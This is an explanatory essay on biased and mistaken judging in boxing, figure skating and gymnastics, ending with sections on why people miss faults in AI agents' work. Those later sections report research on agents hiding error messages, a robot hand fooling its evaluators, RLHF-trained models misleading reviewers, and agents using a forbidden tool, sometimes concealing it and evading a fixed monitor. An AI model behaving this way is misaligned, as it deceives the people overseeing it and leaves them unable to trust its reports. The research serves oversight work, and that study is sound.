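Boxing shows that the order in which officials combine judgments can matter as much as which ones they drop. In a professional bout, three judges each decide who won every round. Each judge's vote goes to the boxer who won most of the rounds on that judge's card, and a boxer with at least two votes wins the bout.

A partisan judge can easily exploit this. In a 12-round bout, the judge only has to give the favoured boxer seven rounds to secure one of the two votes the boxer needs, and can pick the closest rounds to avoid criticism.

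*They were robbed!* (Baumann and Singleton, 2024) proposes instead that each round go to the boxer most judges chose, and the bout to whoever won the most rounds. A dishonest verdict on a round would then count only if another judge had chosen the same boxer. A partisan judge doesn't know how the others will mark, so they wouldn't be sure which rounds to mark dishonestly. Marking more rounds dishonestly would work better but would also be easier to notice.

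Baumann and Singleton tested the idea with a mathematical model. The two boxers are equally good, and each judge misreads 10% of rounds at random. Two judges report what they see. The third wants one boxer to win, but pays a cost for each round awarded to the wrong boxer, which represents criticism from fans and pundits. They then simulated 12-round bouts. These were the results when each boxer had truly won six rounds, so that a draw was the right outcome:

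| Scoring method | Favoured boxer wins | Other boxer wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current method | 47.0% | 11.2% | 41.8% |
| Majority in each round | 13.4% | 19.3% | 67.3% |

The new method reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Across all the simulated bouts, undeserved wins were 12.5 times as common for the favoured boxer as for the opponent under the current method, and still about twice as common under the new one.

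Counting by rounds also makes honest mistakes less likely to change the winner. In a three-round bout where Blue deserves to win the first two rounds and Red the third, the three judges make nine decisions. If two of those decisions are wrong, there are 36 possible pairs of mistakes. Under the current method, Red wins if two judges each get one of Blue's rounds wrong, which can happen in 12 ways. Under the new method, Red wins only if two judges get the same Blue round wrong, which can happen in six ways.

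So far the evidence comes from calculations and simulations, not real bouts, and the main results assume that only one of the three judges is partisan. Two partisan judges who agreed beforehand which rounds to steal could decide all of those rounds, so the proposal protects much better against one partisan judge than against collusion. It also doesn't help with errors the judges share. The published version, *They were robbed!* (2025), calls the method consensus scoring and claims only that it makes a single partisan judge less likely to swing a close bout.

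Skating already combines its marks item by item, as Baumann and Singleton recommend for boxing, yet the French judge's marks still affected the ice dance result. A boxing judge changes the result of a round only by casting the deciding vote, but a skating judge's grade usually goes into an average and shifts it slightly.

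## Do secret marks, published marks or checks on judges reduce bias?

Hiding which judge gave which mark doesn't seem to have made figure skating fairer, and it made unfairness harder to find. Publishing each judge's marks helps outsiders catch biased judges, but skating judges still favour compatriots. Checks on judges can encourage accuracy, but a judge who is compared only with the rest of the panel can do well by guessing what colleagues will give.

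### The 2002 Olympic pairs event

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian pair beat Jamie Salé and David Pelletier of Canada, although most observers thought the Canadians had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said that her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dance. She later retracted that statement. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a gold medal too.

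The alleged deal involved five judges. At that time, each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters, and the majority decided, so five of the nine judges could settle the result. A similar scandal occurred at the 1998 Olympics, when a judge taped a Ukrainian colleague, Yuri Balkov, saying in advance how he planned to rank the contestants.

Nobody has proved the 2002 deal from the marks, and according to Braeunig, statistical analyses found no direct evidence of misconduct by the French judge. That is weak evidence of honest judging, because a judge who votes with a corrupt majority doesn't stand out from the panel.

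*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) describes the ISU's two-stage response. From the 2002–03 season, the ISU stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, and a computer excluded some judges' marks at random. Panels at major championships grew from nine judges to 14, and later shrank to 12. The ISU then introduced the points system that separates difficulty from quality, first at some events in 2003–04 and then at all events a year later.

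### Why hide the marks?

If marks are public, a Russian and a French judge who agree to favour each other's skaters can each check that the other kept the agreement. If marks are secret, the French judge can promise a high mark, give an honest one and deny it. The Russian judge knows this, so has less reason to make the deal. A secret ballot discourages vote buying in the same way. Secrecy should also protect a judge from a national federation that wants its instructions followed.

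The random draw was meant to make deals less reliable. With three of the 12 judges ignored, any one judge's marks had a 25% chance of not counting, so a group that wanted to be certain of the result needed more members.

Secrecy also stops journalists, researchers and rival teams from checking the judges. The American federation opposed it for this reason and kept publishing judges' marks at its own national competitions. Secrecy also doesn't fully protect against deals, because the ISU still published the marks without names. If a judge had promised a skater an unusually high mark and nobody on the panel gave one, the other party to the deal would know the judge had broken the promise.

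The random draw made the scores noisier. John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, calculated that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at the 2006 World Championships would have swapped places if no judges had been dropped at random. In 2010 the ISU began shuffling the order of the marks on its score sheets, which made this kind of calculation much harder. It had already removed the link between judges and marks from some older score sheets online. Both steps hindered outside analysts, but they would not have stopped judges from trading votes, since those judges knew what they had agreed.

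### What happened to bias when the marks were secret

With the names hidden, researchers could no longer compare a judge's marks for compatriots with colleagues' marks for the same performance. Zitzewitz instead compared each skater's scores on panels that included a compatriot with the same skater's scores on panels that didn't:

score = skater's usual quality + leniency in that round + b × compatriot on the panel + error

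The effect, b, combines the compatriot judge's favouritism with any change in the other judges' marks, including changes from vote trading. The method can't separate the two, but their total is what matters to a rival skater. Zitzewitz also adjusted for competitions in the skater's home country or region, where skaters may perform better.

The method assumes that skaters don't skate better because a compatriot is judging. The data support this, since having a compatriot on the panel didn't significantly raise the difficulty of a programme or reduce deductions for obvious faults such as falls, neither of which the judges control. Zitzewitz also tested whether skaters got higher scores from panels with more judges who shared one of their initials, and found that they didn't.

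He had 2,976 performances from before the scandal, 3,678 from after it with secret marks on the old scale, and 15,159 with secret marks and the points system. These are the estimates:

| Marks and scale | Effect in points | Share of within-performance spread | Share of spread between skaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, old scale | 0.053 | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| Secret, old scale | 0.064 | 17.8% | 5.2% |
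| Secret, points system | 0.612 | 13.7% | 5.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the effect "increased slightly after the reforms", while Braeunig quotes 17.8% for the old scoring system and 13.7% for the new one, which looks like a fall. Both are correct, but the 17.8% comes from a period when the marks were already secret, so the apparent fall doesn't show whether secrecy reduced bias. The first two rows can show this because the scale stayed the same, and the effect rose by about a fifth between them.

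Between the second and third rows, the effect falls relative to the judges' disagreement but barely changes relative to the gaps between skaters. This is because judges disagreed more about each performance under the points system, relative to those gaps. The same bias would therefore be harder to spot on a score sheet, but it could still change the placings about as much.

The third sample also has a larger share of junior competitions, where the effect was smaller. When Zitzewitz reweighted the sample to match the mix of events before the scandal, the effect rose from 0.612 to 0.768 points. If the within-performance spread stays the same, that is about 17% of the spread, so most of the apparent fall disappears.

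The rise after the marks became secret is also very uncertain. It was 0.011 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.055 if the two samples are independent, so secrecy could have eliminated the effect or tripled it. In a 2014 article, Zitzewitz wrote that biases grew by about 20% after anonymity and that transparency seemed the better approach, but didn't mention that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

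Other changes at the time should have reduced the effect, because larger panels dilute one judge's favouritism and judges who had just watched an international scandal had reason to be careful. So the estimates provide no evidence that secrecy worked, though they are too imprecise to show that it did harm.

Skaters also still benefited from compatriots who were judging other disciplines, a sign of vote trading that Zitzewitz had found before the reforms. Under the points system with secret marks, a compatriot on the skater's own panel raised the judges' combined marks for elements and programme by 0.390 points. Each other discipline at the same event with a compatriot on its panel added another 0.094 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

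### Putting the names back

The ISU ended anonymity from the 2016–17 season, so outsiders could again link marks to judges. A BuzzFeed News analysis of top competitions soon identified 16 judges who consistently preferred skaters from their own country. Two of them, Chen Weiguang and Huang Feng, judged at the 2018 Olympics, and BuzzFeed News reported that the ISU later suspended both for favouring Chinese skaters there. Chen received a two-year suspension and a ban from the 2022 Olympics, and Huang received a one-year suspension.

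These cases show that published marks can help catch biased judges, but they don't show that the threat of being caught makes other judges fairer. Marks were public at the 2026 Olympics, and most judges still favoured skaters from their own countries.

Fang and Ho (2024), in *The effect of transparency on subjective evaluations*, tested transparency in skating more directly. According to Braeunig, they did not find that public marks reduced bias, although they didn't adjust for individual judges' leniency. This matters less if the same judges worked before and after the change, because constant leniency would affect both periods equally.

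Evidence from ski jumping suggests the opposite. Bouwens and colleagues (2022) compared competitions with spectators to those held in empty venues during the pandemic. Judges put foreign athletes at a greater disadvantage when there were no spectators, according to a press release from LMU, the Munich university where some of the researchers work. This comparison tests the effect of a crowd, though Braeunig counts it as evidence for publishing marks. Ski jumping was still on television, and the judges may have been responding to the noise or to the thought of being booed.

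Basketball offers a more encouraging example. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that referees in the NBA, North America's professional league, were biased against players of another race, by enough to affect results. The bias later disappeared, and Mercier and Heiniger think, in *Judging the Judges* (2018), that the publicity around the first study was the most likely reason. This suggests that publishing an analysis may do more to reduce bias than publishing the raw marks. Zitzewitz recommended that the ISU release its marks as a ready-made dataset, because he had spent a long time extracting them from web pages and PDF files. That would help outside researchers without giving vote traders any new information.

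### Who appoints the judges?

Public marks may reduce bias less in skating because national federations can read them too. Publication exposes judges to more public criticism if they favour a compatriot, but also increases the risk of disappointing the federation that decides their next assignment if they don't. If a neutral body appoints the judges, public criticism and the wish to be reappointed both discourage favouritism.

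Zitzewitz found that ski jumping's international federation, which appoints judges for events such as the Olympics, picked the least biased judges, while the national federations that appoint skating judges picked the most biased. In the skating system he described in 2012, the International Skating Union or the host country decided which countries would supply judges, and those countries' federations chose them.

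Through appointments, a federation can select judges who already favour its athletes and give other judges a reason to favour them too. Joy Goodwin, who wrote a book about the 2002 pairs event, says some judges know that if they disobey, their federation's president "will never throw them a good judging assignment". This pressure is harder to detect than biased selection, because a judge who has adapted to the federation's wishes looks just like one who was biased from the start.

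After 2002, people discussed letting the ISU choose skating judges, but this apparently didn't happen. The reform seems sensible, but comparing skating with ski jumping can't establish how well it would work, partly because ski jumpers' style is simpler to judge than a skating programme. The reform also wouldn't eliminate bias, since later studies found that ski jumping judges from several countries favoured compatriots.

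Central appointment doesn't guarantee better judges either. During the 2013–2016 Olympic cycle, most gymnastics panels had two kinds of execution judge. Officials drew the ordinary judges at random from the national federations' nominees, and the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) handpicked the reference judges. Artistic and rhythmic gymnastics panels usually had five ordinary judges and two reference judges.

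The two reference judges had much more power. If they roughly agreed with each other and their average differed from the panel's score by more than a set amount, the final execution score was halfway between their average and the panel's score. Each reference judge's mark then made up a quarter of the final score, while each of the three panel marks left after trimming made up a sixth.

Mercier and Heiniger compared the accuracy of the hand-picked reference judges with that of the other judges. They found no significant difference in artistic gymnastics. In the other disciplines, the reference judges were no more accurate, and in some cases less accurate. They recommended keeping the reference judges, because larger panels are more reliable, but removing their special power. They compared only general accuracy, so the reference judges could still have been less biased towards compatriots.

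### Staying close to the panel

The easiest way for a federation to choose good judges is to check how far each judge's marks are from the panel's average. But judges who know they are assessed this way have a reason to stay close to the average whatever they saw.

Lee (2004), in *Outlier Aversion in Evaluating Performance*, examined whether figure skating judges avoid giving outlying marks. According to Braeunig, judges who had given an extreme mark gave marks closer to their colleagues' afterwards, probably because they were worried about their careers.

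Some movement back towards the panel would happen by chance. Suppose a judge usually marks 0.1 above the others and then marks one skater 0.4 above. Even without outlier aversion, we would expect the next mark to be about 0.1 above. A judge worried about standing out would move even closer to the panel, perhaps matching it exactly. Lee therefore used a statistical model of how each judge's marks changed from one skater to the next, adjusting for the judge's leniency.

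Secret marks should weaken this motive, because the public can't single out a judge without knowing who gave which mark. Zitzewitz's data provide weak evidence of this. After the names were removed, the gap between the highest technical mark and the median grew from 0.26 to 0.31 points on the old scale. But larger panels tend to have a higher top mark anyway. The gap was also no wider when a compatriot was on the panel, so compatriot judges don't seem to have used the secrecy to give outrageous marks.

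Judges may also conform because they trust their colleagues. Mercier and Heiniger report that when Filip Boen and colleagues let gymnastics judges see the marks others on the panel had given, the judges adapted their own marks to match. In a 2008 paper, Boen and colleagues attributed this to "informational influencing", in which people use others' opinions as evidence of the right answer. For example, a judge who sees four colleagues give 8.0 may reasonably wonder whether 8.4 was a mistake.

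Conformity has a different effect on the score depending on what judges conform to. Imagine a routine that deserves 8.0, for which five judges would independently give 7.6, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4:

| What the judges do | Marks | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark independently | 7.6, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 | 8.0 | 0.32 |
| Move halfway to the panel's average | 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.16 |
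| Move halfway to the 8.4 they expect a champion to get | 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.16 |

If the judges move their marks towards the panel's average, the score doesn't change, but they seem to agree twice as closely as they really did. If they can't see each other's marks and move towards what they expect their colleagues to give, the gymnast's reputation raises the score by 0.2 points. The spread of marks is the same in both cases, so an official who checks only whether the judges agree can't tell which one happened.

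Hiding colleagues' marks during a competition stops judges from copying each other, but it doesn't make them independent. They can still guess each other's marks, and most will make similar guesses about a famous athlete.

### How gymnastics grades its judges

FIG began developing its Judge Evaluation Program in 2006. Mercier and Heiniger rebuilt the statistics behind it using data from the 2013–2016 competitions. The program helps FIG choose judges for major events, give them feedback and find suspicious marks.

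It compares each mark with a control score, the best available estimate of what the routine deserved. The difference is then divided by the normal judging error for a routine of that quality on that apparatus:

graded error = (judge's mark − control score) ÷ normal error

The division is needed because judges make smaller errors on better routines. Suppose the normal error is 0.3 points for a weak routine and 0.1 for an excellent one. A mark 0.2 points too high is then about 0.7 of the normal error on the weak routine and twice the normal error on the excellent one. The program also allows larger errors on the pommel horse than on the vault, because the pommel horse is harder to judge.

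The program grades a judge over a whole competition by squaring these errors, averaging them and taking the square root. A perfect judge would get 0 and a typical one gets about 1. Squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones.

The program also flags individual marks that are unusual for the judge who gave them. The limit is twice the normal error multiplied by the judge's overall grade, with a minimum of 0.1 points. Suppose the normal error is 0.1 and a judge adds 0.2 for a compatriot. If the judge's grade is 0.7, the limit is 0.14, so the program flags the mark. If the grade is 1.5, the limit is 0.30 and the program doesn't flag it. Erratic judges can therefore hide favouritism more easily, but they also get worse grades, which should make them less likely to get important assignments.

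About 5% of marks are flagged. A flag doesn't prove cheating, because the judge may have made an honest mistake or been the only one to get it right. Large disagreements lead to a careful video review after the competition and, rarely, to sanctions.

### Does the program reward accuracy or agreement?

During a competition, the control score is usually the median of the panel's marks. Suppose four of five judges miss a fault and give 9.5, while the fifth sees it and correctly gives 9.2. The median is 9.5, so the four judges who missed the fault appear perfect. If the normal error is 0.1 points, the accurate judge appears to have made an error three times that size. A video review could correct this, but smaller disagreements may never get one.

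Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge that a judge can be "accurate but out of consensus with the other inaccurate judges". They warn against relying on the median to assess a judge on one routine or in a small final, but argue that it gives a very accurate picture over many competitions.

That is reasonable if the other judges' mistakes vary from one routine to the next, because every judge will then be unlucky sometimes. It is not reasonable for errors that panels make repeatedly. If a champion's reputation adds 0.1 points to everybody else's marks for routines around 9.5, a judge who resists it will look too strict every time. If the normal error is again 0.1 points and the judge is otherwise typical, the judge would get a grade of about 1.4 on those routines. An equally skilled judge who shared the bias would get about 1.0, so a judge who wanted a better grade would have to add the 0.1 too.

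The same weakness makes one of the program's findings hard to interpret. In artistic gymnastics, female judges' marks were about 15% more accurate than male judges' marks. Women there judge different apparatus and receive different training, but a smaller gap also appeared in trampoline, where men and women judge together after the same training. Mercier and Heiniger suggest the gap exists because more women take part in the sport, which gives federations a larger pool of potential judges. Braeunig points out that women might be more reluctant to give outlying marks. The analysis relied mainly on panel medians, so either explanation would produce the same result.

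Control scores from video could distinguish accuracy from agreement, but they have problems too. In each discipline, two to seven members of a technical committee review each routine after the competition. Some committees average their members' marks, while others talk until they agree on a score. Members may be friends with the judges they are evaluating and may know those judges' marks. Mercier and Heiniger proposed clear guidelines for these reviews, because a reviewer who starts from the panel's marks may repeat the panel's mistake.

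## What do people miss when they see only part of an AI agent's work?

In 2017, researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to a grasp, and training made the hand behave more like the clips they chose. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it seemed to be holding the object but wasn't. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

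That was an early experiment with a system far simpler than today's agents. The people watching had the same difficulty as the judges who saw photographs of the cross on rings, because a flat picture from one side leaves things out. Unlike the gymnasts, though, the robot hand had in effect positioned itself to suit the camera, because training rewarded whatever looked right on screen.

People who review current agents miss some faults because the record omits them, and overlook others that it shows. In a 2026 experiment, participants fixed only 28 of 71 faults that a coding agent's tests had not caught, and they were usually confident about the work they got wrong. Training an agent on people's approval could make such faults more common.

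### What the evaluator sees and what the evaluator assumes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how this can happen. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a developer fits a model that predicts their choices, and the AI system then trains to score well on that model. Earlier theory assumed that these people saw everything that happened. If they do, enough comparisons reveal how much better they think one outcome is than another, and training can aim at what they want.

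Now suppose the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Call the full course of events s and its true value G(s). The evaluator sees a record of it, O(s), such as a log or a final message. Several different courses of events can produce the same record, so the evaluator has to guess which one lies behind it. Write B(s′ | O(s)) for the probability that the evaluator gives to each possibility s′. The apparent value of the work is then an average over those possibilities:

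apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator tends to prefer whichever record has the higher apparent value, though not every time:

chance of preferring X to Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (apparent value of X − apparent value of Y)))

The number β is larger for an evaluator whose choices are more consistent. With enough choices, the developer can work out the differences in apparent value between records. The true values affect the calculation only through the evaluator's guesses, so training selects the behaviour with the highest average apparent value.

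An evaluator can guess too high or too low. The overestimate is the apparent value minus the true value when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimate is the same thing in the other direction. For any way of behaving, it follows that:

average apparent value − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the agent that training selects differs from the truly best agent in both apparent and true value, the selected agent has the higher apparent value and the lower true value. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for the selected agent, which means the evaluator overestimates it more than the best agent, underestimates it less, or both.

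Lang and colleagues call the first effect deceptive inflation. It occurs when an agent appears more valuable than the best agent and the evaluator overestimates its value by a larger amount. An agent can meet this definition without intending to deceive, so the robot hand would qualify.

They call the second effect overjustification. The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent's work has a lower true value because the agent has given something up to make a good impression. They compare this to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

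### A backup that may not have worked

An invented example shows both effects. An agent backs up a laptop and succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 10 points. A failure with an error message is worth 0, because the owner knows to try again. A hidden failure is worth −10, because the owner may wipe the laptop, believing the files are safe.

The evaluator sees only the log, which contains no errors and looks the same whether the agent succeeded or had a hidden failure. If a success is worth 10 points and a hidden failure −10, a trusting evaluator who assumes that 90% of clean logs mean success values a clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 points. A sceptical evaluator who assumes 50% values it at 0.

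The agent could report its errors or hide them. It could also report errors and, after each success, make the owner sit through a demonstration that the files can be restored. The demonstration removes all doubt but wastes 1 point's worth of the owner's time. On average, the three ways of behaving come out like this:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value to the trusting evaluator | Apparent value to the sceptical evaluator |
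|---|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Hides errors | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Reports errors and demonstrates each success | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Training on the trusting evaluator's choices favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation, even though this is by far the worst option for the owner. Training on the sceptical evaluator's choices favours the demonstrations, which is called overjustification. A sceptical evaluator doesn't reward the agent for hiding errors, but also treats honest work as worthless unless the agent proves it.

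With these numbers, simply reporting errors never has the highest apparent value. Hiding them does if the evaluator thinks more than about 77% of clean logs mean success, and the demonstrations do if the evaluator's estimate is lower.

The evaluator could avoid the problem by knowing how each agent behaves. A clean log always means success if the agent reports its errors, but only 60% of the time if it hides them. An evaluator who used the right figure for each agent would get the true values in the table. Lang and colleagues show that this holds generally for an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, a case they call unrealistic. An incomplete view therefore distorts training only when the evaluator makes a wrong assumption about the part they can't see.

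They also tested the theory on small simulated tasks. In one, an agent installed graphics software and could suppress the error messages. Whether training produced an agent that suppressed them depended on how suspicious the simulated evaluator was, and the change happened at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues got better results when they told the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and what the evaluator would assume about the rest. In four settings designed to show the failures that a partial view can cause, training with this extra information found the best behaviour in three, although they put one of those successes down to luck, and ordinary training found it in none. The extra information isn't always enough. If an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the evaluator's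 choices can't show which they would prefer.

No real people did the evaluating in these tests, so the tests show what follows if evaluators reason this way, but not how often people accept bad work.

### Code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured this with 36 people who could write at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit its code, run their own examples and ask it questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand in each task, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

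The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which is a fault that the visible checks do not reveal. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with known outcomes (39%). They rated their confidence in the finished solution from 1 to 5, and 34 of the 43 ratings for unfixed defects (79%) were a 4 or a 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when a defect remained and 4.30 when the participant had fixed it, so the ratings were nearly useless for telling whether a defect remained.

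Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although part of that gap is probably the time the repair took. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they succeeded (4.14 against 3.49). These ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others. Eye-tracking and heart measurements didn't reliably predict who would catch a defect.

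Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what each participant did, which shows where the checking broke down:

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant found no evidence of the defect and left it in | 34 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it | 4 |
| The participant fixed it | 28 |

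Participants did more than the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 failures, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. Often the extra checks couldn't have exposed the fault. In 23 cases they were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. To expose the billing fault, a participant had to think to test a charge together with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero.

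Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People with more experience using AI agents did no better than others.

The fault itself mattered even more. Participants fixed 75% of the billing faults but only 8% of the faults in a timetable task, where the code merged classes that ran back to back. The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted, so it is not a general rate for code review.

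### Does one visible failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its checks. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful, and that one success may be enough to end the effect.

The 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. It also doesn't fit the explanation very well. If a failure makes people more alert and the effect then wears off, the share of silent defects they fix should fall back to about 39%, the rate among participants who had not yet reached the visible failure in that set of three tasks. Instead it fell to 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, but with so few cases, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

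The improvement between the two halves of the experiment is based on more data. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. They were then shown how their solutions had actually performed, and afterwards they fixed 51%. The share who did extra checks stayed at just over 90%, but more of the checks addressed something that could go wrong. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since participants had also become more familiar with the tasks.

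The tasks were short and the faults artificial, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes felt low. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) similarly criticize the field's controlled studies for mostly using artificial checking tasks. A programmer whose own customers will see the bill might check the refunds more carefully, but might also have a hundred times as much code to read.

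### A clearer display

If people check the wrong things, a better display might direct them to the right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants ordered the pizza, tried this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, which has a long text log and screenshots. Among completed attempts, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

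The second study compared three types of summary for tasks the agent had finished. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, one was a short text with links to the evidence, and one was a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

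Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst. It shows that the agent had a sensible plan, but the agent can still get the answer wrong by reading the wrong price off a page.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts here follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published:

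| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught no additional errors. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although with so few people the data are also compatible with no gain in speed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

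The display may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, so participants would see a tick even if the report was wrong.

Better displays help people find things they are already looking for. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people specific questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. With a new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%, though one participant's very low score with the old display explains some of the accuracy gap. Reviewers looking for faults have a harder job because nobody tells them what to look for.

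### Hidden faults and overlooked faults

A fault is hidden if it doesn't appear in what the reviewer is shown, however carefully they look, and overlooked if it does appear but they don't notice it. The same fault can be hidden from one reviewer and overlooked by another who has more to look at. In the pizza order, the log listed three items but the cart held two. Someone with only the log couldn't have known that an item was missing. The participant could also see the cart in the browser, but overlooked the missing item.

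By this definition, participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues overlooked all the silent defects they missed, because the faulty code was on the screen. But many participants relied on test results that looked the same with or without the fault. If they had received only a notice that the code had passed its checks, as a busy manager might, all those defects would have been hidden.

The agent's omissions are the hardest faults to see. In most of the wrong recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to a section of appetizer recipes whose heading was visible on the page. A reviewer can check the log of pages the agent read and compare each recipe with its source, but neither step shows that a recipe is missing. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants said the new display made it possible to check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

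Hidden and overlooked faults need different remedies. To find a hidden fault, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the record, which might come from opening the cart or running the program on new data. To find an overlooked fault, the reviewer needs time, skill or a hint about where to look. Adding detail to the record can make hidden faults visible, but the reviewer may still overlook them because there is more to read. In the first and third Magentic-UI studies, participants complained that there was too much to read or check. Rhythmic gymnastics judges had a similar problem with five gymnasts moving at once, and missed most of the faults in a video they could all see clearly.

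*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens. Whether that's true depends on the task. A customer can check a pizza order by opening the cart, but the cart wouldn't show that the agent had typed the customer's card number into the wrong website along the way.

People can review everything an agent does, but it takes a lot of work. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators went through every step of agents' work on 305 computer tasks. For each step, they recorded which part of the task the agent was attempting, whether that part was feasible, and whether the agent had made progress on it or completed it. When two people independently labelled the same work, they agreed closely, scoring between 0.85 and 0.99 on a scale where 0 is the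 agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The annotators' agreement suggests that people can judge an agent's steps consistently when they see nearly all of them and have enough time. It doesn't prove that the annotators were right, since they might share a misunderstanding. The annotation took between 5 and 20 hours per task, far longer than most people would spend checking work they had delegated to save time.

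### Can training teach an agent what its evaluators can't see?

Neither agent in these user studies had learned from the participants' verdicts, so the faults were not adapted to escape their notice. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults in their study, and Magentic-UI's were ordinary mistakes. The main difference between judging agents and judging sport is that an agent that learns from such verdicts can become better at passing review without becoming better at the task, as the robot hand did.

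Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens with real evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved more of the models' output after training, although it was correct hardly more often. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

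That evidence now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs in the original code, which they think may explain much of the result. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute the theory that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but there is little direct evidence of how much this training changes what human reviewers accept.

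Agents trained on automatic rewards provide clearer evidence. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a search task and a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Before training, the models used the tool less than 1% of the time. Training rewarded only the final answer, and afterward all three models used the tool almost every time.

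The agents mostly didn't conceal their cheating. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of responses presented the answer as the result of an ordinary search. The rest of the cheating succeeded without concealment because the reward didn't depend on how the agent got the answer.

Adding a second AI system as a monitor worked for all three models only if the monitor kept learning. With a fixed monitor, two of the models still used the forbidden tool almost every time by the end of training, and the third used it 37% of the time. In one training run that Li and colleagues plotted, use of the tool fell and then rose again as the agent found ways past the monitor. When the monitor trained alongside the agent, use of the tool fell to about zero.

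### Do athletes play to the judges' view?

Athletes and coaches adapt to judges too. The rules intend much of this, as when a skater replaces a spin with a harder one for its higher base value. But playing to the judges' view improves the mark without improving the performance. Baseball catchers do this when they make pitches look like strikes, and footballers do it when they tumble after a light touch to fool the referee.

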